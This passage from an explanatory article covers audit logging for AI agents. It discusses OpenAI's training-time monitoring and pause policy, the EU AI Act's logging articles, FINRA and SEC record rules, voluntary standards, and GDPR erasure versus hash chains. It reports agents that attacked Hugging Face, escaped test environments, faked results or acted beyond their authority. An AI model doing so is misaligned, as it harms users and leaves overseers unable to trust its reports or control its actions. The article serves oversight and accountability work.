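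OpenAI has since decided that models will examine agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and on June 27 an alert alone was not enough. The expectation that staff will pause when unsure is probably a more important change than the monitoring.

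METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

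The EU's AI Act has three articles on logs, and they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitoring it after its sale, and to monitoring its operation. Only remote biometric identification has a list of minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use.
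- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs if they are under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer must also monitor how the system operates and report serious incidents.

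These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

None of the three articles requires a signature, a hash chain or any other way to detect tampering. The provider and the deployer may keep the logs themselves. The articles also don't require anyone to query an outside system to see whether an action had its intended effect. A plain text file that records each tool call, and that the operator can edit, could therefore satisfy much of Article 12, provided it covered the relevant events.

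Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the cases above. A log entry from the Medicare portal on June 18 would have had to be kept until December 18 if the duty had applied. But even if the logging duties had been in force, they would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the Act largely exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market.

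The duty in Article 26 to monitor operation comes closest to requiring that somebody read the records. It sets no deadline for reading them.

### What must American brokers keep?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their many steps can make outcomes hard to trace. The report suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, track their actions and decisions, limit what they can do, and decide where a human should be involved. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

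The report creates no new obligations. Existing rules apply whether a person or a program does the work. FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their business. Rule 4511 requires them to keep their books and records, for six years where no other period applies, in a form that complies with Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4.

Rule 17a-4 is much stricter about alteration than the AI Act. A firm that keeps required records electronically must either store them in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete audit trail that includes the time of every change and deletion and makes it possible to recreate the original. The rule doesn't prescribe hash chains or signatures, but either option addresses the risk that an employee changes "executed" to "blocked".

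The firm may still run the storage system itself, but it must designate an executive or an outside party who can give regulators access to the records. This is weaker than requiring an independent custodian to hold them.

| Source | Binding? | Tamper evidence | Independent custody | Check of each action's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No | No |
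| Rule 17a-4, through FINRA Rule 4511 | Yes | Protected storage or an audit trail | No | No |
| FINRA's 2026 report | No | No | No | No |

The rules also apply only to certain kinds of records, such as orders to buy shares and business messages to customers. It is less clear whether a firm must keep an agent's internal reasoning about an order. A firm could therefore comply with the storage rule and still be unable to explain why its agent placed the order.

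### Voluntary standards

Companies can seek certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It covers subjects including security and reliability, and calls for logs of what a system does. Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a system that examines an agent's actions before they run and produces tamper-evident receipts, which is more than the AI Act requires. Hardware-backed records such as TRACE are also optional.

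No law obliges a company to adopt any of these. But a customer or insurer can require one by contract, and the shop could then be in breach if it kept no receipts. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should ask which agent it covers, when somebody last tested that agent, and whether the test compared the agent's reports with the outside system.

### Can a record be permanent and erasable?

The European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organization no longer needs it. This right conflicts with the use of a hash chain, because if the shop deletes the customer's name from the record for order 4417, an auditor sees the same failure that a dishonest edit would cause.

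Despite this right, the shop can keep data that European or national law requires it to keep, such as tax records, or that it needs for legal claims. An American retention rule doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a broker with European customers would need another legal ground to keep those customers' records for six years. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

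Putting only a hash of the personal data in the chain is a common idea, but it does not guarantee that the data can be erased, because an email address can be as easy to guess from its hash as a refund amount. If the shop deletes the customer's address at her request but keeps the plain hash, an employee with an old mailing list can hash each address on it and find hers.

Adding a long random number before hashing, as with the refund amount, also makes erasure possible. The shop keeps the address and its random number in a separate file outside the chain, and deletes both when the customer asks for erasure. The chain still verifies because nothing in it has changed, and nobody can test a guessed address against the hash without the number. Encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and later destroying that key works similarly.

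Both methods depend on deleting every copy, including backups, exports and anything an outside custodian holds. A witness has an advantage over a custodian with complete records because it has no customer data to delete. The shop must also check the remaining fields, since an order number can identify the customer if another database still links the two.

Erasure limits what an auditor can verify later. If the shop deletes the customer's address and the text of her notice, nobody can check again whether the notice went to the right person. The shop should check this before deleting them and keep the result without her personal details: "The outbox contained one notice, and its address matched the one on the order."
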